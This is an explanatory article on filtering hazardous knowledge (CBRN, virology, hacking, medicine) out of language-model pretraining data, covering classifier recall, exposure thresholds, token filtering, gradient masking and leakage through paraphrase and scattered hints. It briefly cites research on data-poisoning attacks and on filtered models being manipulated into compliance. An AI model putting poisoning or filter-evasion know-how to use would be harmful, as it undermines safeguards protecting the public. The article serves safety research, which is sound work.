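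In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues noted that someone with a search tool could look the information up without a model's help. This was a fair reply when models mainly answered questions, but it is less convincing now that models carry out long tasks by themselves. The researchers also suggested that the weakness could be useful, because a company that keeps its weights private could train one filtered model for everybody and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only when a vetted scientist is using it.

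### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a group of subjects known as CBRN. They spent more of their effort on finding a good classifier and compared six:

- A small language model that they fine-tuned on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text.
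- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, with a prompt containing written rules about what counts as harmful.
- Two classifiers that compare an ordinary model with one specialised in CBRN text (by fine-tuning in one case and by examples in the prompt in the other). If the specialised model predicts a document much better, the document is probably about CBRN.
- A very cheap statistical classifier that looks at words and pairs of words.
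- A list of suspicious names, which scores a document by how densely they occur in it.

The researchers had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU to produce harmless documents, and a version without refusal training answered WMDP questions to produce harmful ones. The researchers rated most of the classifiers by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if precision and recall are both high. Sonnet with its written rules scored highest at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94.

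Running Sonnet over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the small model did most of the filtering. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents. At the setting they chose, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. Mathematics scores varied with the filter's threshold but showed no clear trend.

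Chen and colleagues describe this as a reduction of 33%, although the score dropped by only 2.9 points. They count from 25%, the score for pure guessing. The unfiltered model was 8.7 points above that level and the filtered one 5.8 points above it, so the share of its lead that the model kept was

$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67,$$

and it lost the remaining third. Counting from chance is reasonable, because a reduction measured from zero could never come near 100%. But it makes a small difference look large when the unfiltered model knows little. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points, which is minor next to 33.7 but matters for a difference of 2.9. The researchers also picked this setting from several that they had tried, which may flatter the result slightly.

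At least on the biology questions, the unfiltered model scored lower than a program that always picks the longest answer would. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the 8.7 points came from knowledge and how much came from clues in the wording, which no filter could remove.

O'Brien and colleagues' results look somewhat better on the same scale. On their full set of biology questions, the strong filter cut the model's lead over guessing by 46% and the weak filter by 42%. The two studies used different models, corpora and selections of questions, so the difference between 33% and 46% may not mean much. Both show that a filter can lower scores on hazardous subjects while leaving general abilities roughly unchanged.

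### A better classifier and a worse filter

Sonnet was the best classifier in Chen and colleagues' tests but too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried it as the second step of a two-step filter, after the small fine-tuned model. Adding it made the filter worse, and the resulting model scored slightly higher on CBRN questions than a model trained on unfiltered text. Some of that increase could be noise, as it is hard to see how removing harmful documents would teach a model about weapons. Adding the list of names to the small model made no consistent difference.

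The researchers suggest that the test documents caused this. A model had written all of them as answers to exam questions, so they were tidy, on topic and clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Real web pages mix subjects and mention dangerous things in passing. Sonnet may have been excellent at telling harmful generated answers from harmless ones but less good at judging real pages. The researchers also think that harm is hard to define in written rules, and that the small model had learned finer distinctions from its labelled examples.

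An F1 score on generated documents was a poor guide to the filter's effect, which Chen and colleagues discovered only by training complete models and testing them. They had also looked through samples of flagged text and confirmed that it contained the kind of information they wanted to remove, but this check could not reveal what the classifier missed.

This would be a bigger problem for a diffuse method such as backward planning than for hazardous virology, where experts can agree on many clear examples. A developer who asked a model to generate documents that "contain backward planning" would probably get textbook explanations. A classifier could score very well on those and still miss a passage about a cook who counts back from dinner time to decide when to start.

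### Knowledge and propensities

Other groups that filtered training data in 2025 had less encouraging results, and O'Brien and colleagues discuss two of them. One, led by Maini, removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from the training data of small models. The other, led by Li (not the first author of *The WMDP Benchmark*), also studied toxic text. Both groups gave their models safety training afterwards and found that the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts than unfiltered ones. They suspected that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it.

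That explanation does not fit the biology results, in which the model's lack of knowledge helped. O'Brien and colleagues' conjecture about precise knowledge would reconcile the two by limiting the explanation to propensities, such as toxicity or a readiness to go along with harmful requests, and excluding scientific facts.

One of their experiments bears on part of this hypothesis. They took two of Maini's 1.7-billion-parameter models, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and tried to get them to comply with harmful requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the replies to 250 requests for compliance, correctness and specificity. After further training on examples of compliance, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. When the prompt contained examples of compliant answers, the filtered model was considerably more likely than the unfiltered one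 to follow them.

Filtering toxic text therefore offered little protection, which is consistent with the hypothesis. But this result is hard to compare with the biology result because Maini's models were a quarter of the size, had a different filter and had gone through safety training. The test also measured willingness to comply, whereas WMDP measures knowledge. A cleaner experiment would filter a fact and a habit out of the same corpus, using equally good classifiers, and compare the results.

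The hypothesis also combines two properties of scientific knowledge, that it is precise and that it comes from a small share of the documents. The details of a virus have both properties, but long multiplication is completely precise and appears in documents of all kinds. Multiplication is not a propensity, since a model either gets the product right or it doesn't, yet the documents containing it are spread about as widely as those containing rudeness.

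O'Brien and colleagues did not try to determine whether filtering works because of precision or because of the small number of documents. A developer might hope to filter out a mathematical method if precision is the reason, but the biology results are weak evidence about such a method if the number of documents matters more. The second explanation seems more plausible, because a filter has no effect on the documents it leaves in.

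### What developers have disclosed

Several large developers say they filter hazardous material, but they have published few details. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed such statements in 2025, including ones from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and found none that explained precisely what the developer had removed, how much, by what method, and how well the filter had worked. Chen and colleagues' study answers some of these questions for an experimental model, which they describe only as medium-sized.

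Stella Biderman, a researcher who worked on the biology filter, told Fortune (2025) that companies keep quiet about pretraining for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks. She said OpenAI and Anthropic "are incredibly secretive".

OpenAI describes its filtering in most detail for gpt-oss, the models whose weights it released in August 2025. In the model card, OpenAI says it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", and reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that the company cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. This is milder than removing every flagged document, since a model can still learn a fact from the remaining half if more than one document states it. For GPT-5, which users can reach only through the company's servers, OpenAI describes "rigorous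 filtering" in general terms and mentions personal information and sexual content involving minors.

Developers of specialised biology models, which train on genetic or protein sequences, have been more definite about what they leave out. Maiwald and colleagues call data filtering the preferred safeguard for these models. The makers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi). The makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. They reported that the model became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly any worse elsewhere.

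Sequence databases make this kind of filtering easier because they label each entry with its organism. Maiwald and colleagues could therefore remove viral proteins by name, along with close relatives from other organisms, without needing a classifier to judge what a document was about. Even so, filtering affected their largest model unevenly. It made predictions of mutation effects clearly worse for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but hardly changed them for the family that includes influenza.

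The most recent disclosure concerns hacking. In October, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed cyber-related data while developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. The model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, against 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. It still did better than the model it replaced, so the filtering offset only part of the new model's improvement.

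Finding vulnerabilities is closer to a general method than recalling the WMDP facts is. It depends on understanding how programs work, and much of that understanding presumably comes from the general coding skills that Moonshot wanted the model to keep. This may be why the reduction was modest, though nobody outside the company can tell how thorough the filter was.

*Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* (The News International, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI removed vulnerability research from the text for a later stage of training and from its reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. A filter on pretraining documents would have left those tasks in place, and a model can learn a skill by practising it even if it has never read a description of it.

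## What a classifier misses, and when the misses matter

A filter that catches 98% of its targets leaves 2% in the training data. Whether that 2% matters depends on how common the targeted material was before filtering and how much text a model needs to learn it.

### From recall to residual share

Developers usually decide in advance how much text a model will train on, so other documents replace the ones a filter removes. If the replacements come from the same stream and pass through the same filter, some of them will contain the target too.

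Suppose a share *p* of all documents contains the target, and a filter with recall *r* removes only such documents. Out of *N* documents it removes *prN* and passes (1 − *pr*)*N*. Among those it passes, (1 − *r*)*pN* still contain the target. The residual share *f* is the new density of target documents divided by the old density *p*:

$$f = \frac{(1-r)\,pN}{(1-pr)\,N}\cdot\frac{1}{p} = \frac{1-r}{1-pr}.$$

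Marosi and Antal used a special case of this formula for a filter that discards chess games in which a check occurs. Their constants imply that *p* was 0.942, since few games go by without a check. With recall at 98%, the formula gives these values:

| Share of documents with the target | Residual share | Documents the developer must collect for each one kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.005 |
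| 10% | 2.2% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 3.9% | 2 |
| 94.2% | 26% | 13 |

When the target is rare, the replacements are nearly all clean and the residual share is the miss rate. In the chess case, about six of every 100 games are clean and about two contain a check that the filter missed, so roughly a quarter of the games that pass contain a check. Cutting the residual share to 2% would require a recall of 99.88%, or missing only about one target in 850.

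False positives slightly raise the residual share, because they remove clean text that would have diluted the missed documents. The formula also treats every target document alike. The documents a filter misses may contain less of the target than those it catches, since a passing mention is harder to spot than a whole article.

### The cost of removing a common target

Most of what a virology filter removes by mistake is harmless, so a more precise classifier saves useful text. Precision helps little with a method that appears throughout the corpus. If half of all documents use the method, a filter with 98% recall and 90% precision removes 54% of the corpus, and one with the same recall and perfect precision still removes 49%. Even the correctly removed documents teach the model other things. For example, a model that never trains on recipes that count back from dinner time will know less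 about roasting.

The last column of the table shows the same problem in terms of how much more text is needed. Chess players produce plenty of games, so a researcher can discard twelve of every thirteen. A developer who already trains on much of the usable web can't collect thirteen times as much text.

Removing smaller pieces instead of whole documents would discard less data if the target fills only a small part of each document. Positions in which a player is in check make up about 7% of the chess data but occur in about 94% of the games.

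### Which filter had 98% recall

*Beyond Data Filtering* attributes the 98% recall and 44% precision to the trained classifier that O'Brien and colleagues built, but their appendix gives these figures for the blocklist. They chose the classifier's threshold so that it would remove about 5% of the text for the final stage of training. The classifier flagged a document if any passage in it scored above only 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1.

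The 44% is also a poor guide to the filter's precision on the web. Targets made up 36% of the 30,330 test documents but are surely much rarer among web pages. The list flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents, so if 0.5% of those documents were real targets, its precision would be at most about 6%.

Recall depends on which targets the testers collected, though not on how common targets are. Most of the test targets were WMDP papers or rewritten versions of them. The researchers drew the rest from web pages that the list had already flagged, and another model labelled them. The test therefore could not show what the list misses on ordinary web pages. The filtered models' low scores on biology questions are better evidence. Anthropic's researchers likewise learned more from trained models than from classifier scores.

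### How many exposures a fact needs

Documents that a classifier misses do no harm if there are too few of them for a model to learn the fact. Researchers can measure how many exposures a model needs by inventing facts and controlling how often it trains on them. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into a billion tokens of educational web text. Each person appeared between 1 and 256 times. Models with about 40 million parameters rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer, and recall rose from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures. Models trained with 4-bit arithmetic needed about 1.5 times as many exposures as those trained with 16-bit arithmetic.

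If a laboratory detail appears in 200 documents, a filter with 98% recall leaves about four of them, which by this measure is too few for a model to learn it. But the number of exposures isn't the only factor. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained a 70-million-parameter model on web text mixed with 320,000 biographies. It learned almost none of them, even after about 3,000 exposures to each.

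The two results are consistent if the density of exposures matters more than their number. Ten exposures in a billion tokens is one per 100 million tokens, whereas 3,000 exposures to each fact in Gu and colleagues' run of 512 billion tokens is one per about 170 million.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by the limited capacity of a model. Training makes the model use its weights for whatever reduces its prediction errors most. A fact that comes up very rarely earns less than a small improvement on ordinary web text, so the model does not store it, however long the training continues. A larger model has already learned the more rewarding patterns and has room for rarer facts. Their theory predicts a threshold frequency

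$$f_{\text{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}},$$

where *M* is the model's capacity and α describes how quickly larger models improve on web text. In their experiments the exponent was about 1.15. At that rate, a model about 30 times larger would make up for a filter that reduced a fact's density to 2%.

Larger models usually train on more text. If the corpus grows in proportion to the model, the number of exposures needed at the threshold is proportional to $M \cdot M^{-1.15} = M^{-0.15}$, so a model ten times larger would need only about 30% fewer. This agrees with *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which found that the number of malicious documents needed to alter a model's behaviour stayed about the same as models and corpora grew.

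However, a classifier with a fixed recall misses more documents as the corpus grows. *Beyond Data Filtering* therefore uses the sabotage result to argue that larger models need more accurate classifiers.

Commercial models show a similar pattern, though with less experimental control. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Across 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the model's size and of the number of publications on the topic, which together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy.

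None of this establishes how many misses are safe. In *LMEnt* (2025), models learned some facts they had seen only one to ten times and forgot some they had seen more than 1,000 times. How much an exposure helps also depends on its language. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models on invented facts such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles", some in English and some in Arabic. For a model with 360 million parameters, reading a fact in one language was worth 0.9% as much as reading it in the language of the question. With 7 billion parameters, it was worth 5.9%. An Arabic document that an English filter misses may therefore help little with questions asked in English, but a user could ask in Arabic.

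Some evidence suggests that procedures have thresholds too. Gu and colleagues replaced every document containing the word "slope" in a mathematics collection with worked examples of finding the slope between two points. Models learned the calculation only when the examples were common enough or the model was large enough. The experiment tested a single procedure in a few fixed formats, which is closer to a school exercise than to a method that appears in many kinds of writing.

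### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from language models while keeping related biology. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, only about 23% of which had no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only half of the tokens in these were medical. A document filter must therefore either discard a lot of non-medical text or let many medical passages through.

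They compared it with two kinds of token filter. Masking leaves the medical tokens in the text as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the original.

Both need a classifier that can classify single tokens, and nobody had labelled medical tokens by hand. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features people can often interpret, and selected 600 features with medical descriptions. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which any of the features was active at all, so that a phrase like "insert the catheter" would be labelled as a whole. Finally, they trained a small classifier on the labels. It uses the text on both sides of a token, because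 a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security.

Token filtering gave the better tradeoff. For the same loss of medical ability, it did less damage to biology than document filtering did. To compare the two across model sizes, Rathi and Radford measured how well each filtered model predicted medical papers and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well:

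$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{computation used by the filtered model}}{\text{computation an unfiltered model needs for the same loss}}.$$

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. Both slowdowns were greater than for smaller models, but other researchers dispute what this means for the largest models.

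The 7,000 figure is probably less certain than the 30. In this kind of training, computation grows with roughly the square of the model's size, so a model trained with 7,000 times less computation would have about 22 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the series, so the 7,000 figure seems to rely on extrapolation. Even if it is off by several times, token removal was far more effective.

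The slowdown also shows differences that exam scores miss. Models trained with document filtering and with masking both scored near chance on two medical exams, but their written answers differed more. When asked how adults get botulism, the document-filtered model mentioned food poisoning but mixed up the bacteria, while the masked model attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

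To catch up with the unfiltered model, the model with token removal needed further training on 13 times as much text from medical papers as a model that had unlearned medicine through RMU. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model. Filtering was about ten times less effective when it started after 40% of the training, so a developer can't train the model on unfiltered text first and filter only the later text.

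Token removal made refusals easier to train. After refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and hardly ever refused ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model learns to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. That distinction wouldn't help with toxicity, because toxic passages consist of words that also appear elsewhere in the training data, as do most passages that use a general method.

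### Wrong labels

The token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens. To find out how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford deliberately made it worse by flipping some of its labels at random. Flipping 10% of them, for example, raises the error rate to

$$0.89 \times 0.10 + 0.11 \times 0.90 \approx 0.19.$$

Filtering became much less effective when the error rate first rose a little, but further increases had little effect. If a few missed tokens provide most of the benefit of an unfiltered corpus, the last few points of recall matter more than all the earlier ones.

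A developer with a poor classifier can still get high recall by lowering the threshold. Rathi and Radford tried thresholds that removed increasing shares of the tokens, up to about half. The most aggressive filters removed nearly all the medical text along with much of the harmless text. With enough computation, models trained on the remaining text learned the other subjects but not medicine. These models were worse at everything than lightly filtered models of the same size, so a developer who makes up for a poor classifier this way needs a larger model to get the same performance on the harmless subjects.

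This works because the filter removes a larger share of the text on medicine than of the text on other subjects. For a diffuse method, a low threshold might remove three quarters of the documents that use it and half of the rest. Large models that can learn cooking and commerce from what remains could probably learn the method too.

Random errors may also be milder than real ones. A filter that randomly misses 2% of virology text leaves every fact at about 2% of its original frequency. A filter that never recognises forum posts may also miss 2% of the text overall, but it leaves in every forum mention of a fact.

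Better training can correct some systematic errors. Rathi and Radford trained a larger classifier on labels from a very small model. The larger classifier was more accurate than the small model at classifying tokens, but less accurate at classifying whole documents.

### Confining what the labels miss

*Beyond Data Filtering* addresses misses with Selective Gradient Masking, which keeps dangerous text in the training data but is designed to store what the model learns from it in a small set of weights that developers can later delete. In the main experiment, this set covered one of the 32 attention heads (which combine information from different tokens) and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each layer.

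The training software treats text in three ways, depending on its label:

- For text labelled as dangerous, it adjusts only the reserved weights.
- For text labelled as safe, it switches the reserved weights off, so the model has to manage without them.
- For everything else, it trains the whole model normally.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Unlabelled dangerous text changes these weights most during training, though it could change any weight, because they already predict such text well and the model relies on them to process it. The researchers confirmed that unlabelled target text changed the reserved weights much more than other text did.

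They tested the method on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to be forgotten. They hid the labels of a growing share of the Spanish text. An ordinary filter that missed even a small share let the model learn a good deal of Spanish, whereas gradient masking lost its effect slowly. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens that nobody had marked. After deletion, its Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was

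$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%.$$

Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. An ordinary filter has 100% leakage by definition, because everything it misses trains the whole model. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny.

The researchers also tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using Wikipedia's own topic labels. Gradient masking removed more biology than a filter that dropped the biology articles, and more than a stricter filter that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. It kept some of the medicine and chemistry that the stricter filter lost. But the masked model learned other subjects more slowly, as if it had lost about 5% of its training computation. When the researchers then trained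 the models on biology, the masked model and the strictly filtered one each took 350 steps to recover it, while a model that had unlearned biology through RMU took 50.

Spanish stories and biology articles are easy to separate from the rest of the corpus, but a method used across many kinds of text probably could not be confined to the reserved weights. The developer trains the model to predict safe text with those weights switched off, so if the safe text includes recipes and detective stories that depend on reasoning backwards, the remaining weights have to learn to reason that way. The more text the developer labels as safe, the more thoroughly these weights learn it. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a method that appeared in only a few kinds of text might still be separable.

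### Recall as an engineering problem

These results support the optimistic view that missed documents are an engineering problem. Rathi and Radford raised their classifier's F1 score on web pages from 0.81 to 0.89 by training small models specially for the task, and better classifiers produced better filters even when each removed the same share of tokens. Developers can also lower thresholds, filter tokens instead of documents, and confine some of what still gets through. This view seems largely right for specialised biology, where the targets are rare and recognisable, and each additional point of recall leaves more facts with too few exposures for a model to learn them.

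The numbers are less favourable for a diffuse method. Suppose a tenth of the 410 million documents in O'Brien and colleagues' corpus use the method. A filter with 98% recall would miss 820,000 of them, and one with 99.9% recall would still miss 41,000. Nobody knows how many examples a model needs to learn such a method, but if the number is close to the tens or hundreds that often suffice for facts, even 99.9% recall would not be enough.

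Token filtering does make some methods easier to filter out. If an invoice lists three chairs at £40 each, a program could check the arithmetic and hide only the total of £120. It would sometimes hide a number that happened to be the product of two others nearby, but it would leave nearly all the text in place. A developer might remove much of the multiplication in the training data this way, because software can recognise a correct product without understanding the document.

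Nothing similar exists for reasoning backwards from a goal. In a sentence like "we eat at seven, so the oven goes on at five", it isn't clear which tokens a filter should hide. Hiding "five" removes the answer, but the order of the sentence still shows someone starting from the goal. People would have to agree on what counts as an instance before they could measure or improve a classifier's recall.

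## Leakage through paraphrase, fragments and scattered hints

A filter can work as designed and still let the target content through. The content may be paraphrased in words the filter does not look for, appear as a fragment in a document about something else, or be spread as hints across many documents, none of which anyone would think to remove. A better classifier can catch most paraphrases and many fragments, but scattered hints give it little to detect.

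### The same content in other words

The best evidence on paraphrase comes from attempts to keep benchmark questions out of training data. A benchmark measures little if the model has trained on its questions, so developers search the corpus for them, usually by matching text. GPT-3's developers, for example, looked for runs of 13 words that occurred in both the corpus and a benchmark. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) showed that reworded questions easily get past such a search. A language model reworded each question until the matching software no longer detected it. In one arithmetic problem about ducks, "lay 16 eggs per day" became "produce 16 eggs each day".

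They then trained Llama 2, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, on the reworded questions. Its MMLU score rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, and its score on GSM-8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. Training on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions still raised its MMLU score to 80.9%. The model went through the MMLU questions 16 times, which is much more exposure than meeting a few by chance in pretraining, so gains this large are unlikely in practice. But the rewording clearly kept nearly everything the model needed to answer the original questions.

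Yang and colleagues caught most of these questions with a better detector. They used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, to find the training examples most similar to each question, then had GPT-4 judge whether they were the same question. This method had F1 scores between 0.94 and 0.99 on reworded and translated MMLU questions, while searching for runs of ten words scored 0 on every reworded set. The test was fairly easy, because half the pairs were rewordings and the other half were questions paired at random, whereas a real corpus contains many passages that resemble a question without being the same question.

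Paraphrases also occur in real corpora without anyone planting them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, meaning training examples that would teach a model to solve a test problem, however different the wording. Two programs that flatten a nested list count as duplicates even if one keeps a list of unfinished items and the other calls itself repeatedly. The researchers found duplicates of all the problems in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and of 76% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a programming competition site. They searched all of the later-stage training data but only 1% of the pretraining data.

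No standard method removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. All the methods together removed about 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. A language model used as a judge did much better, but when the training example posed a more general problem than the test, it missed 30% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP, measured against the researchers' own labels. This matters for a filter meant to remove a method, because a method is more general than any problem it solves.

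Spiesberger and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on that half, and equally on the other half, of which the model had trained on no version at all. Training on texts that resembled the puzzles without being duplicates hardly helped. At a more realistic dose, with four rewritten versions of each puzzle among 10,000 training examples, three models scored 10 or 11 points higher on the unseen puzzles than models trained on clean data. (For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the clean model got worse.)

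The models had apparently learned how to solve this kind of puzzle. In the first experiment, they may have learned it partly from the worked solutions, which a stronger model had written. Either way, if a filter removed every version of one puzzle, the model would still learn to solve it from the other puzzles. However, a reworded question about one virus would presumably help little with a question about another.

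Paraphrase therefore helps methods get past a filter more than it helps facts. Laboratory facts are also harder to reword, because a text about the canarypox virus can hardly avoid the name. The exam filters failed because they matched whole phrases, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist flagged a document if it contained two suspicious terms anywhere. But a writer can easily describe reasoning backwards from a goal without using any particular word.

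Translation changes the names, but a developer can sometimes filter the text first. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes removing test questions from an English corpus before translating it into 36 languages, since translated questions can evade text matching and still raise a model's scores. The developer still needs a multilingual classifier for pages originally written in other languages.

### Scraps inside harmless documents

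GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, learned some basic French although its developers had trained it on English documents. Rathi and Radford trace this to scraps of French in the English text, such as a joke that ends with a six-word French sentence. Any filter that sorts whole pages by language will keep such a page, and removing the page would also discard its English. Token filtering can remove only the French if the classifier recognises it.

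*Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) measured how much translated text was in the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters that could translate although nobody had deliberately trained it on translations. The researchers' software tagged the language of each token, picked out passages that mixed English with one of 44 other languages, and searched these for pairs of sentences with the same meaning. About 1.4% of all passages mixed languages, and 0.34% contained at least one translated sentence, which came to more than 30 million sentence pairs.

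In a sample of 100 mixed English and French passages, only 20 contained ordinary translations. Others contained names and book titles in the original language, conversations that switched between languages, or unrelated French and English text from the same page.

To find out how much PaLM's ability to translate depended on these passages, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models on similar text, each time replacing more of it with other text. The table gives BLEU scores for translation from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no sample translations in the prompt. BLEU scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the wording matches a human translation.

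| Text removed | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Passages with translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| All mixed-language passages | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| All text detected as non-English | 1.1 | 17.3 |

The passages with translations made up only 0.5% of the training examples. Without them, the smaller model lost 59% of its score and the larger one lost 7.5%. The larger model could still translate to some extent after training on what was supposed to be English alone, though only from languages in the Latin alphabet. Some of this ability probably came from foreign text that the software had missed, and some from words that look alike in two languages. (The paper also gives this model a score of 25.9 with five sample translations in the prompt, but that column repeats the one before it exactly, so the figure may be a copying error.)

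The larger model made better use of weak evidence, so a filter that works on a small test model may be much less effective on a large one, though two model sizes do not establish a trend. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine, where filtering impaired larger models more. The difference may be because ordinary text in two languages contains a lot of indirect evidence about translation, whereas text about gardening or football contains little about medicine.

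Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) later tested which mixed-language documents help a model learn to translate. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, they trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on equal amounts of English and one other language. Removing the roughly 2% of documents that mixed the two languages lowered the average BLEU score from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the documents with translations, about 0.3% of the corpus, raised the score to 20.2. Restoring instead the much more numerous documents that mixed languages without translating raised it only to 12.4.

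Part of the loss arose because the model trained without mixed documents often didn't write German when asked. It wrote German only 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the unfiltered model. Its German translations were also vaguer. For example, it translated "his kids and his wife" as "his family and his wife" and left out "immediately" from another sentence. Scores on reasoning and general understanding hardly changed in either language. Similarly, Shao and colleagues found that the models' internal representations of sentences with the same meaning were still similar across the two languages, but those of individual words matched much less closely.

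Word pairs such as "immediately" and *sofort* are rather like narrow facts, and the model learned them mostly from the few documents that put them side by side. It learned the general correspondence between the languages from text that never compared them. Filtering out the mixed-language documents therefore removed much of the model's knowledge of word pairs but left its grasp of the general correspondence nearly intact, at least in models of this size.

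Scattered fragments also teach a skill more easily than a fact. Any French sentence teaches a little French, so millions of fragments can teach the language even if no two are alike. A fragment that names the right viral vector helps only with that fact, which has to recur often enough for the model to learn it. Language-identification software can find most of the French, and a token classifier can find the name of a virus, but neither would recognise a fragment of backward reasoning.

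### A hidden city, a biased coin and an unnamed function

Sometimes a model can infer a fact even when no single training document contains a recognisable piece of it for a filter to find. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 worked out which cities lay behind codes such as "City 50337" from distances and directions alone. Exact distances from three known cities would normally fix a point on the globe, but the researchers changed each distance at random by up to 200 kilometres and then rounded it, so the model had to combine more of them.

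The researchers trained GPT-3.5 ten times, each time on about 25,000 examples covering five hidden cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. When asked which city a code stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time. On five-option questions about the city's food, with wrong options taken from nearby countries, the models gave the right answer a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing.

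The setup made this easier in two ways. An instruction in every example identified the codes as stand-ins for real cities, which narrowed the possible answers. The researchers also chose famous cities, because GPT-3.5 was biased towards them. When the hidden city was Ankara, the model answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby places in Turkey. Obscure answers are therefore harder to infer than famous ones, which is somewhat reassuring because most facts a developer would want to filter are obscure.

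Each example in the coin experiment gave less evidence, because it was a piece of program code with the result of only one coin flip. Two of the four coins were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails. The biased coins landed on their favoured side 70% of the time in half the training runs and 80% in the other half.

Distinguishing 70% from 80% takes many flips. The number of heads in *n* flips has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, where *p* is the chance of heads. To be right 90% of the time, one needs a cutoff that lies 1.28 standard deviations from both expected totals, which gives

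$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.28\,(\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3} + \sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2})}{0.8 - 0.7}\right)^2 \approx 121.$$

An exact calculation in the paper gives 122. No single example therefore contains more than a tiny part of the answer.

When asked whether a coin's bias was 70% or 80%, all the models leaned towards 80%, but those trained on the 80% coins leaned further. This difference alone let the researchers correctly identify which coins 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models had trained on. The models also exaggerated the bias, predicting heads more than 90% of the time for a coin that landed heads 80% of the time. The researchers could not say why. GPT-3.5 failed to tell biased coins from fair ones, while GPT-4 did this well.

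The hidden functions are closer to a method. The researchers used 19 simple functions with random six-letter names, and for eight of them added examples that combined them with other functions or numbers. The model could define many of the functions, and in a separate run it defined one that adds 883. It could also work out a function's input from its output, although it had never been trained to do this.

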